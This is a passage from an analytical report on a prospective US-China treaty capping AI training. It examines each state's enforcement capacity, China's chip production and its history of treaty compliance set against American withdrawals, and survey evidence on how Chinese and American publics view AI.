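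Continuous monitoring would help most. Network taps and power sensors that an international treaty required for foreign inspectors could also send their data directly to the central government, as the automatic air monitors did, so mayors would no longer control the information. Linfen shows that the sensors would still need guarding. Beijing could also ban unregistered clusters and the sale of chips to them, instead of leaving the equipment legal as it did with cryptocurrency mining machines. None of these measures would work if China's leaders no longer wanted the limit.

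The US government has almost the opposite difficulty, because it has no general law that lets it stop a company's training run on safety grounds, and presidents have limited power to create one by decree. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the requirement less than 15 months later. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Congress could give a regulator the power to license or halt training, though companies would lobby against the bill and could challenge the law in court. Once in force, such a law would probably be harder to evade quietly than a Chinese campaign, because federal inspectors don't depend on a mayor for their pay, and employees and journalists can expose violations more safely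 than in China. American states also compete for data centres with tax breaks, but a governor who hid a cluster from federal inspectors would have to worry about courts and newspapers outside the governor's control.

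## China's capacity to withstand outside pressure, and its treaty record

The powers that let Beijing stop a Chinese company could also help it defy foreign governments. Sanctions and inspections put less pressure on a state that can direct money and electricity into AI, make its own chips and keep its projects secret. Such a state might still choose to comply with an AI treaty, and China's record with other agreements gives some idea of when China would.

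### Money, electricity and people

Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes how the Communist Party kept firm political control without giving up innovation, although many Western observers had expected China to have to choose between them. The Party invested heavily in education, let scientists join research networks abroad, and tolerated private companies under its supervision. China now trains so many of its own engineers that foreign governments could do only limited damage to its AI industry by refusing visas or ending research partnerships.

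Electricity is even less of a constraint. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. A million H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts, or 0.35% of that. (Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, so the real share would be several times higher.)

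Money gives China less of an advantage than it seems to. The state's third chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, announced a budget of $500 billion in 2025, although their spending has fallen well behind. But Beijing can keep funding chip factories that lose money for years, which private investors rarely do. That ability would matter most if other countries stopped selling to China.

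### Replacing foreign chips

China is still vulnerable to outside pressure over chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 2026 output would supply as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the share at about 4%, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes 2 million chips.

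The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but not enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

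Other forecasts are more favourable to Huawei. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else, though that wouldn't solve the memory shortage. The state-run Global Times reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) that Huawei expects to have its next chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early.

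Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is a poor measure of whether China could break a treaty, though it is a good measure of commercial competition. The 240,000 chips with Chinese memory equal about 120,000 H100s on paper, enough to finish the 10^26-operation run in 24 days. If Huawei's less mature software halved their efficiency, the run would take 48 days. An embargo could therefore leave China far behind and still not stop it from breaking a training cap. Beijing would have to take the chips from companies that badly want them, but it has the power to do that. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

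### Keeping secrets

A Chinese engineer who learned of a forbidden training run would have few safe ways to report it. Newspapers answer to the Party, and so do the courts that would hear any complaint of retaliation. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as COVID-19. Outsiders who collect information also take risks. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, and police raided the offices of foreign and Chinese firms that research companies for investors.

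This kind of secrecy works better against journalists than against satellites and spies. In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 120 unannounced missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. Democracies can keep large secrets too. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people, from the press and most of Congress, but Soviet spies infiltrated it.

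Secrecy is also a disadvantage for a Chinese government that is keeping its promises. It can't point to a free press or independent courts as evidence that it is complying, so other states will want to inspect China more than they would a more open country.

### Would a self-sufficient China keep a treaty?

The usual argument is that self-sufficiency makes leaving a treaty or cheating on it more attractive, because it weakens the penalty. In the earlier example, deterrence required a 25% chance of detection when the penalty was 300, but 67% when it was 50. If 250 of the 300 came from losing access to foreign chips, a China that could replace all those chips would face a penalty of only 50. A long treaty could itself help China become self-sufficient, by giving Chinese chipmakers years to catch up while American AI companies stood still.

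One reply is that a stronger China would have more to gain from stable rules. Shaffer and Gao describe how membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) drew Chinese ministries, universities, law firms and companies into an international legal system. They developed skills and interests that depended on the system, and China began to use its courts regularly. Exporters have obvious reasons to like trade rules, but it is less clear who in China would benefit from a cap on AI training.

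A better reply is that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard has more reason to race than the leader. If both governments thought a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, China would race while it was far behind, even if the United States paused, but once it had caught up, it would pause if the United States did. Self-sufficiency could therefore weaken both the penalty for cheating and the motive for it. Which effect is larger depends on how much China's leaders fear an AI catastrophe. If they fear it only slightly, a stronger China would be harder to hold to a treaty.

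### The charge of bad faith

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, that China would cheat on any AI treaty. They accuse China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. American law would make American companies comply with an AI treaty, they argue, while Party officials would make sure Chinese companies didn't. In their view, China supports AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny China chips and expertise and to develop AI as fast as possible.

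The claim about the two legal systems is plausible, but Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence about China's conduct. Their only example of it, from the telecommunications industry, is in a footnote. Their historical cases are Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. They also say that computing hours, engineers and electricity can't be inspected or capped, yet they recommend export controls that would have to track chips already abroad, cloud computing and the movement of skilled people. If governments can track these without China's cooperation, they could probably track at least some of them if China had agreed to limits.

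### Trade

China joined the WTO in 2001 and promised to cut tariffs, open markets such as banking and telecommunications, and accept the organisation's rulings. Other members check compliance by bringing cases. If the losing country doesn't change its policy, the winner can raise tariffs on it with the WTO's permission.

China has usually changed trade measures that other WTO members challenged. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts 27 completed cases against China by 2021. China settled 15 of them and acted on the rulings in the other 12. For example, it had charged 25% on car parts imported as kits, instead of the 10% it had promised. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) records that China repealed the charge within eight months of the final ruling. By then the charge had been in force for about four years, and WTO rulings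 don't normally require compensation for past harm. An AI treaty would fail if violations could continue for that long.

Some of this compliance was superficial. UNSW (2017) notes the criticism that China sometimes complied only "on paper". In 2012 a WTO panel found that China discriminated against foreign card-payment companies. China changed its rules, but no American card network got a licence to process domestic payments until 2020. China also cancelled its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case, which Caixin Global's *Why China Hasn’t Broken WTO Rules* (2018) presents as proof that China respects the system. Ten years after cancelling the quotas, China restricted rare earth exports again, this time by requiring licences, which it justified on security grounds.

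American trade officials call China's overall record poor, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says* quotes them as attributing the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy rather than to breaches of existing rules. An AI treaty could have a similar weakness. If it capped training runs but left research, chips and data centres unrestricted, China could obey the cap and put state money into the rest.

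The United States has been a difficult WTO member too. It blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body until the body stopped working in December 2019. In January 2026, a panel ruled against four American energy tax credits in a case China brought, and the American trade office responded that the rules themselves were inadequate (USTR, 2026).

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, promising not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Because inspectors see only the civilian sites that China offers them, other governments have had to rely on intelligence to check whether it keeps these promises. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States considered sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised to stop helping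 nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection.

The promise to negotiate has had little effect. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that China is expanding its nuclear arsenal on a scale that no other member of the treaty matches. But the treaty sets no limit on warheads and no deadline, so it is hard to say at what point an expansion would break it.

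China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. China had carried out 45 known tests by then and has announced none since. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused it of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Trump had announced four months earlier that American testing would resume.

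The public evidence doesn't settle the question. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time of the alleged test. According to a CTBTO (2026) statement, the network can reliably identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far smaller, so its operators could not determine the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake.

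DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to an American scientific study cited by Liang, this can make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only once it is in force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States. By not ratifying it, both governments have helped to prevent the inspection that might settle their dispute. China may also have made remote monitoring harder. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* mentions a 2020 American report that China had blocked the monitoring organisation's access to data from its seismic sensors.

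American officials have since raised their suspicions in confidential talks, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (CNA, 2026) cites an October CNN report that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had suggested it first. China's proposal counts against the view that it will never let American officials into sensitive places, although the discussions are informal and a visit to a site chosen by the host proves little about the rest of the country.

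### Chemical weapons

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, promising to destroy any chemical weapons and to open its chemical industry to inspection. It declared former weapons production sites, which international inspectors confirmed were no longer usable. Inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to Chinese plants. This record shows no significant violation and is the best evidence that Beijing can accept routine foreign inspection of private industry.

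China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is limited evidence of how it would behave under an AI treaty. The US State Department says it cannot certify that China complies with the convention, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could be used as weapons. China rejects this concern. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none ever has. Like China, the United States wanted exceptions for itself, and its law lets the president refuse such an inspection and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Chemical weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear missiles, so China gave up much less than it would under a strict AI treaty.

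### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the evidence came from intelligence agencies and from security firms hired by the victims.

One of those firms, FireEye, reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. Most of the fall came before the pledge. It followed American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in 2014 and overlapped with a reorganisation of China's armed forces. American officials had also threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit, so pressure may have reduced the break-ins more than the pledge did.

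By late 2018, during the trade war between the two countries, American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge. Prosecutors charged two men with working with China's spy agency to steal data from technology companies around the world. China denied it. Such disputes were almost inevitable because the pledge's wording left spying for national security acceptable, and outsiders rarely know who will use stolen files. Dodge and Hochberg mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that in 2025 used an American AI system to attack about 30 targets, including technology and chemical companies, but the choice of targets doesn't prove a commercial motive.

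### The South China Sea

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, accepting its system for settling disputes, but in 2006 it opted out for some subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities. When the Philippines brought a case in 2013, China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about territory and boundaries.

In July 2016 the tribunal ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by building an artificial island at Mischief Reef. China declared the ruling "null and void", and the tribunal could not enforce it. China kept the island, where it has a military base.

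China did let Filipino fishermen back to another disputed reef, Scarborough Shoal, a few months later, after a new Philippine president had put the ruling aside and sought better relations. Chinese ships have since driven Filipino boats away again. China treated access as a favour it could withdraw. This case supports Dodge and Hochberg much better than the cases they chose.

### American withdrawals

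A Chinese official could put together an equally discouraging record of American conduct. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. When it left the 1987 missile treaty, American officials cited Russian violations but also complained that the treaty didn't limit China. It left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 (Washington Examiner, *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*).

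The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It left the World Health Organization the same month, five years after Biden cancelled an earlier withdrawal.

Most of these exits were legal and came with months of notice, which is safer for the other parties than a secret violation. But an exit by the United States would end an AI treaty, while a small violation might not. If each presidential election had a 20% chance of producing a president who would leave, the treaty would have about a 50% chance of surviving three elections. That risk would give China a good reason to keep building its own chip industry even if it intended to comply.

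These exits also weaken Dodge and Hochberg's point about the rule of law, because American law would bind companies only as long as the treaty lasted. Presidents have in practice withdrawn from treaties on their own, even though joining one requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress could make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

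### What predicts compliance

| China's promise | Cost of keeping it | Clarity | Checking | Pressure from others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey WTO rulings | Low to moderate | High | Other members' complaints | Authorised tariffs | Mostly kept, often late |
| No chemical weapons | Low | High | Routine inspections | Little needed | Apparently kept; some US doubts |
| No nuclear tests | Moderate | High | Remote sensors | Others could resume testing | No known large tests; small ones disputed |
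| No commercial hacking | High | Low | Intelligence and security firms | Charges and threatened sanctions | Hacking fell, then recovered |
| Obey the 2016 sea ruling | Very high | High | Satellites and ships | Weak | Rejected |

The best predictor of whether a state will obey a rule seems to be how much it would have to give up. The 2016 ruling was as clear as any and China's response was easy to see, but obeying would have meant giving up a military base and a claim that the government had taught its citizens to regard as theirs. This explains much of the American record too, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when the limits got in the way of weapons it wanted.

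Reciprocity probably helps when the response is quick and hurts something that the government values. China changed its trade rules when other members could raise tariffs, and hacking fell when sanctions were likely. Clarity matters mainly because it lets others agree that a violation has happened. With only five cases this can't be more than a rough ranking, and there were other influences on compliance. (China also closed illegal CFC-11 factories after foreign scientists had detected the gas.)

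The effect of inspection is the hardest to judge. China accepted routine inspections for chemical weapons, which it hardly needed, and states are generally more willing to admit inspectors when they have little to hide. None of the five promises required both a major sacrifice and close inspection, as a strict cap on AI training would.

The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did combine them, but China was not a party. Its inspections ended in 2001, so no inspectors were in place when, according to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned missile in the late 2000s.

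## What Chinese and American publics say about AI

How much either government could concede in an AI treaty depends partly on what its public would accept. In surveys, people in China are far more enthusiastic about AI than people in the United States. But pollsters have mostly asked about AI products, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still want the government to restrain the company that makes it. Excitement, trust, fear for jobs, support for regulation and support for slowing down are separate attitudes, and the evidence from China is much better on the first two than on the others.

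### Excitement and trust

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In China, 84% agreed that AI products and services made them excited, compared with 38% in the United States. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported both percentages in *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋* (2026), taking them from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Its report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), counts people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. All the October figures below come from that survey.

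| Statement | When | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me excited | March–April 2025 | 84% | 38% |
| I trust AI | October 2025 | 87% | 32% |
| I embrace the growing use of AI | October 2025 | 54% | 17% |
| I reject the growing use of AI | October 2025 | 10% | 49% |
| Generative AI will leave people like me behind (poorest quarter) | October 2025 | 36% | 65% |
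| Generative AI will leave people like me behind (richest quarter) | October 2025 | 21% | 47% |
| Business leaders aren't fully honest with employees about job cuts | October 2025 | 39% | 70% |

Chinese and American respondents differ by 55 percentage points on trust in AI but by 37 on embracing its wider use. At least a third of the Chinese respondents trusted AI without embracing its growing use, so the 87% trust figure is a poor measure of Chinese support for wider use.

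Americans are more pessimistic about what AI will do to their country. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative one, and 32% expected equal amounts of both. Of those surveyed, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, so lack of contact doesn't explain the pessimism. Respondents were more optimistic about medical research, which 57% expected AI to help.

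The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, but China wasn't one of them (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans in the poll were barely more positive than negative about AI, whereas two years earlier they had been much more positive than negative, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

### Fear for jobs

Edelman asked survey respondents to choose whether generative AI was more likely to leave people like them behind or to bring them real advantages. The poorest quarter of Chinese respondents were less pessimistic than the richest quarter of Americans. Ipsos also found that people in China were more optimistic than people in North America and Europe about AI's effect on their own jobs and on the job market.

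Americans answer questions about AI and jobs differently depending on whose jobs are meant. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of workers were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. When the Pew Research Center asked in August 2024 about the country as a whole, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more.

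Chinese people can accept AI and still expect it to take jobs. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay on Chinese enthusiasm for AI, cites figures showing that 95% were willing to accept the technology and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

That worry may have grown since the Ipsos and Edelman surveys. Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) described the anxiety in August. *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) reports that unemployment among people aged 16–24 in Chinese cities, excluding students, was 14.9% in June 2026, the highest June figure since the government changed how it calculates the rate more than two years earlier. An economist quoted in the article blamed weak demand as well as AI. A record 12.7 million students were also about to graduate. The unemployment rate had been 14.5% a year before, so AI can't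 yet have made a large difference to the total.

Chinese economists are more worried about AI than the early polls would suggest. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) found that nearly all of them expected AI to hurt employment in the near term, though they disagreed about the long term. On 23 October, China's cabinet told local governments to "exercise prudence" about the pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. The Chinese job data suggest that fear was lower in China than in the United States in 2025, but it is unclear how much of that difference remains.

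### Support for regulation

In the Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, 77% said too little, as did 53% of Republicans and even 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

The size of the majority depends on the question's wording. In a 2025 50-state survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. More than a third chose "not sure", which lowers both percentages.

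The closest Chinese evidence comes from an unusual group, students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the country's two most prestigious universities. Two Peking University researchers surveyed 1,028 of them in April 2024. *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI* reports that 85% of these students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, found that 91% of respondents wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

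These figures look even higher than the American ones, but the surveys asked different questions. A Chinese student satisfied with the existing rules on chatbots would agree that the government should regulate AI, whereas an American satisfied with existing rules would not say that the government had done too little. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more likely to consider current regulation adequate. Chinese support for regulation may therefore be mostly approval of what Beijing already does.

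The obvious sources don't directly compare Chinese and American trust in their own governments on AI. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's chart of the answers, but the chart omits China. Edelman asked people in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

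### Support for slowing down

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

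People who think AI is moving too fast may want fewer data centres nearby, or more time before their employer automates their department, rather than a cap on training. In 2023 polls of Americans about a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov found 58–61% in favour, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities estimated 51%. Both found about a fifth to a quarter opposed.

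AP-NORC also didn't ask whether the United States should slow down if China carried on. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. That view was more common among people aged 65 and over (56%) than among those under 30 (26%), and among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%).

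In the same survey, 36% of Americans also wrongly thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12% thought the United States was ahead. A voter who believes China is ahead could easily oppose an equal freeze for fear of preserving China's lead, even though the freeze would actually preserve an American one.

Evidence on whether Chinese people want to slow AI development is limited and old. The student survey asked whether the development of large AI systems should pause worldwide for at least six months, and 35% agreed, 43% disagreed and 21% were neutral or unsure. When the Center for Long-Term AI asked a similar question, 27% supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and another 6% supported pausing all research on large models. About a third of each sample therefore favoured some kind of pause.

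The students overwhelmingly supported regulation, but more of them opposed a pause than supported one. This is the best evidence that attitudes to regulation and to a pause should be considered separately in China. However, 61% of the students also rejected the idea that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The question about a pause was inspired by an open letter that Elon Musk signed, and the students might have been more willing to accept a limit negotiated by both governments.

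Only 17% of the students surveyed agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but their answers don't represent the views of the whole country. They were young people at universities with strong AI programmes, and many of them will profit from the technology. They also answered more than two years ago.

### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Most international surveys of China take place online. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. The excess of young people probably has little effect on measured trust in AI, which in the Edelman survey was 88% among Chinese people aged 18–34 and 86% among those over 55. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained after they controlled for age and education.

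Leaving out rural and poor people could matter more, but their views would have to differ enormously from everyone else's to remove the gap. If an online survey represented only 70% of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other 30% was excited about AI, the national figure would fall from 84% to 59%, still well above the American 38%. Under the same assumption, the share embracing wider use of AI would fall from 54% to 38%, against 17% in the United States. The results on job fears depend more on who is missing, because poorer Chinese respondents were noticeably more likely to expect AI to leave them behind.

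Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, and this habit is more common in some countries than in others. It could inflate the excitement figure, but it should also inflate agreement that AI products make people nervous. In the Ipsos survey, China was among the most excited countries, yet fewer than half of its respondents said they were nervous, compared with 52% worldwide. The gap was still large on Edelman's question about embracing AI, which used a scale from reject to embrace, so a habit of agreeing would not clearly push answers toward either end.

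Another difference in answering style may make the Chinese figures too low. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found in 1995 that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of rating scales more often than North American students did. If people in mainland China do the same, they are less likely to choose the points that count as embracing AI, and the true gap is slightly larger than it looks.

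It is more troubling that the Chinese figure varies so much between surveys. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put Chinese trust in AI at 72%, compared with 87% in the October 2025 survey, which had a margin of error of about 3 points. American trust was 32% in both. Either Chinese opinion moved very quickly or the result depends on details of the sample and questionnaire, so the gap between the two Chinese figures is not a sound basis for an argument.

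State media pose a different problem, because propaganda can change what people really think. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) promoted a survey in which 69% of Chinese people said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. It attributed this optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Farquharson describes a series in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that presented data labelling and AI video generation as exciting new jobs. Some people in such jobs complained on social media of low pay and repetitive work.

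Surveys can accurately measure opinions that people got from the news, but opinions that depend on favourable coverage could change if the coverage did. Chinese enthusiasm for AI today is therefore weak evidence of how the public would react if the leadership began to describe it as dangerous.

### Fear of answering freely

Respondents may also hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents in China expressed support for the Communist Party. The researchers then used list experiments, which let people answer without revealing their view of any one statement.

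In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so no one can tell which individuals agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

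With this method, Carter and colleagues found support for the Party of between 50% and 70%, which is 20 to 40 points below the apparent support. They consider even these figures an upper bound, because some people may not trust the list either. The method is also imprecise, with a margin of error of around 9 points for groups of 1,000 people and typical variation in their answers.

These experiments give strong reason to distrust answers to direct questions about the Party, but weaker reason to distrust answers about AI. Refusing to praise the Party can look disloyal, while calling a chatbot unreliable usually doesn't. One of the researchers said the students at Peking and Tsinghua seemed relaxed about their survey, even though respondents had to give an account name on the messaging app WeChat to get paid. When asked to rank the risks of AI, the students most often put surveillance first,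 which people trying to please the state would be unlikely to do.

AI is not politically neutral in China, however, because the leadership treats it as a national priority. Asking whether to halt its development touches on government policy more directly than asking whether people are excited about it. Supporting regulation is the loyal answer, so fear could inflate Chinese support for regulation and hide some support for slowing down. Nobody seems to have run a list experiment on support for either.

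Two assumptions could together eliminate the gap between Chinese and American excitement about AI, but both are very hard to believe. The first is that people are as afraid of criticising AI products as of criticising the Party. Fear would then add 40 points to Chinese excitement, and the real figure among people online would be 44%. The second is that nobody missing from the survey is excited. If people online made up 70% of adults, the national figure would then be 31%, slightly below the American one.

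We can therefore safely conclude that the Chinese public feels considerably more favourable towards everyday AI than the American public does, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. We can also be fairly confident that most Americans want more regulation and think AI is developing too fast, because several good samples show similar results. The evidence does not establish that most Chinese people would oppose a limit on frontier models.

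### Why the two publics differ

One reason is probably that new technology has arrived in China together with rising living standards. Asterisk points out that the country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. Many people also went straight from cash to paying by phone. People who lived through this can reasonably expect the next technology to improve their lives too.

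The Melbourne survey found more trust in AI and more perceived benefit across emerging economies, not just in China. In the Edelman survey, 67% of Brazilians trusted AI, twice the American share. Brazil is a democracy with a free press, so censorship can't be the whole explanation for high trust. But only 35% of Brazilians embraced wider use of AI, compared with 54% of Chinese respondents, so China's greater support for wider use still needs explaining.

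According to a Bloomberg analysis reported by IT之家, Chinese people see AI's risks, and differ from Americans mainly in whether they expect to benefit and whether they think technology companies obey the government. Edelman's results support the difference in expected benefits. They also show that 83% of Chinese respondents trusted chief executives to tell the truth about AI, compared with 27% of Americans. The difference in views on obedience is plausible after Ant Group's share sale was halted, but it is harder to test without good Chinese data on trust in government.

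Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese*, begins with differences in economic outlook and job prospects. This makes more sense as a claim about what young Chinese people expect over a lifetime, or about how much they blame AI for their difficulties. Their unemployment rate is too high for it to mean simply that they find work more easily.

Asterisk suggests that apparent Chinese enthusiasm for AI may reflect a fear of falling behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs, many of them in the industrial north-east, while cities in the south grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says this taught people a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity loses everything. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology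 companies to have an AI agent installed. Asterisk argues that survey questions about trust or benefits can't distinguish enthusiasm from this fear.

The criticism of the questions is right, but the evidence that people fear being left behind is mixed. If that fear were the main motive, one might expect more than 21–36% of Chinese respondents to say that AI would leave people like them behind. Asterisk could reply that people who are busy learning to use AI expect to keep up, and that they are anxious because they expect to.

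Chinese and American respondents may have different things in mind when they hear "AI". A June 2026 Brookings Institution analysis found that China concentrates on putting AI into factories, schools, hospitals and research, while the American technology industry talks more about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brookings researcher Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled". If a Chinese respondent pictures a translation app and an American pictures a machine that replaces most workers, they could give opposite answers even if they agree about both technologies. Pollsters could test this by describing the same powerful system to both publics and asking whether their governments should agree not to build it.

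## How public opinion affects what each government can accept

The polls suggest an argument against an AI treaty. Americans want AI slowed down and can vote for politicians who promise to do it, while the Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI. The United States might therefore bind itself to a limit that China would refuse. This argument makes four claims:

- Most Americans want AI development to slow down.
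- American voters can turn that wish into a binding limit.
- Most Chinese people would oppose a limit.
- Their opposition would stop Beijing from accepting one.

The surveys support the claim about what Americans want but don't settle whether most Chinese people would oppose a limit. The claim about American voters' power is weak, and Beijing could probably accept a limit even if its public opposed one. The argument is also incomplete, because a treaty can be written to bind neither country until both have ratified it.

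### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 such measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one of the votes. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four places there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres.

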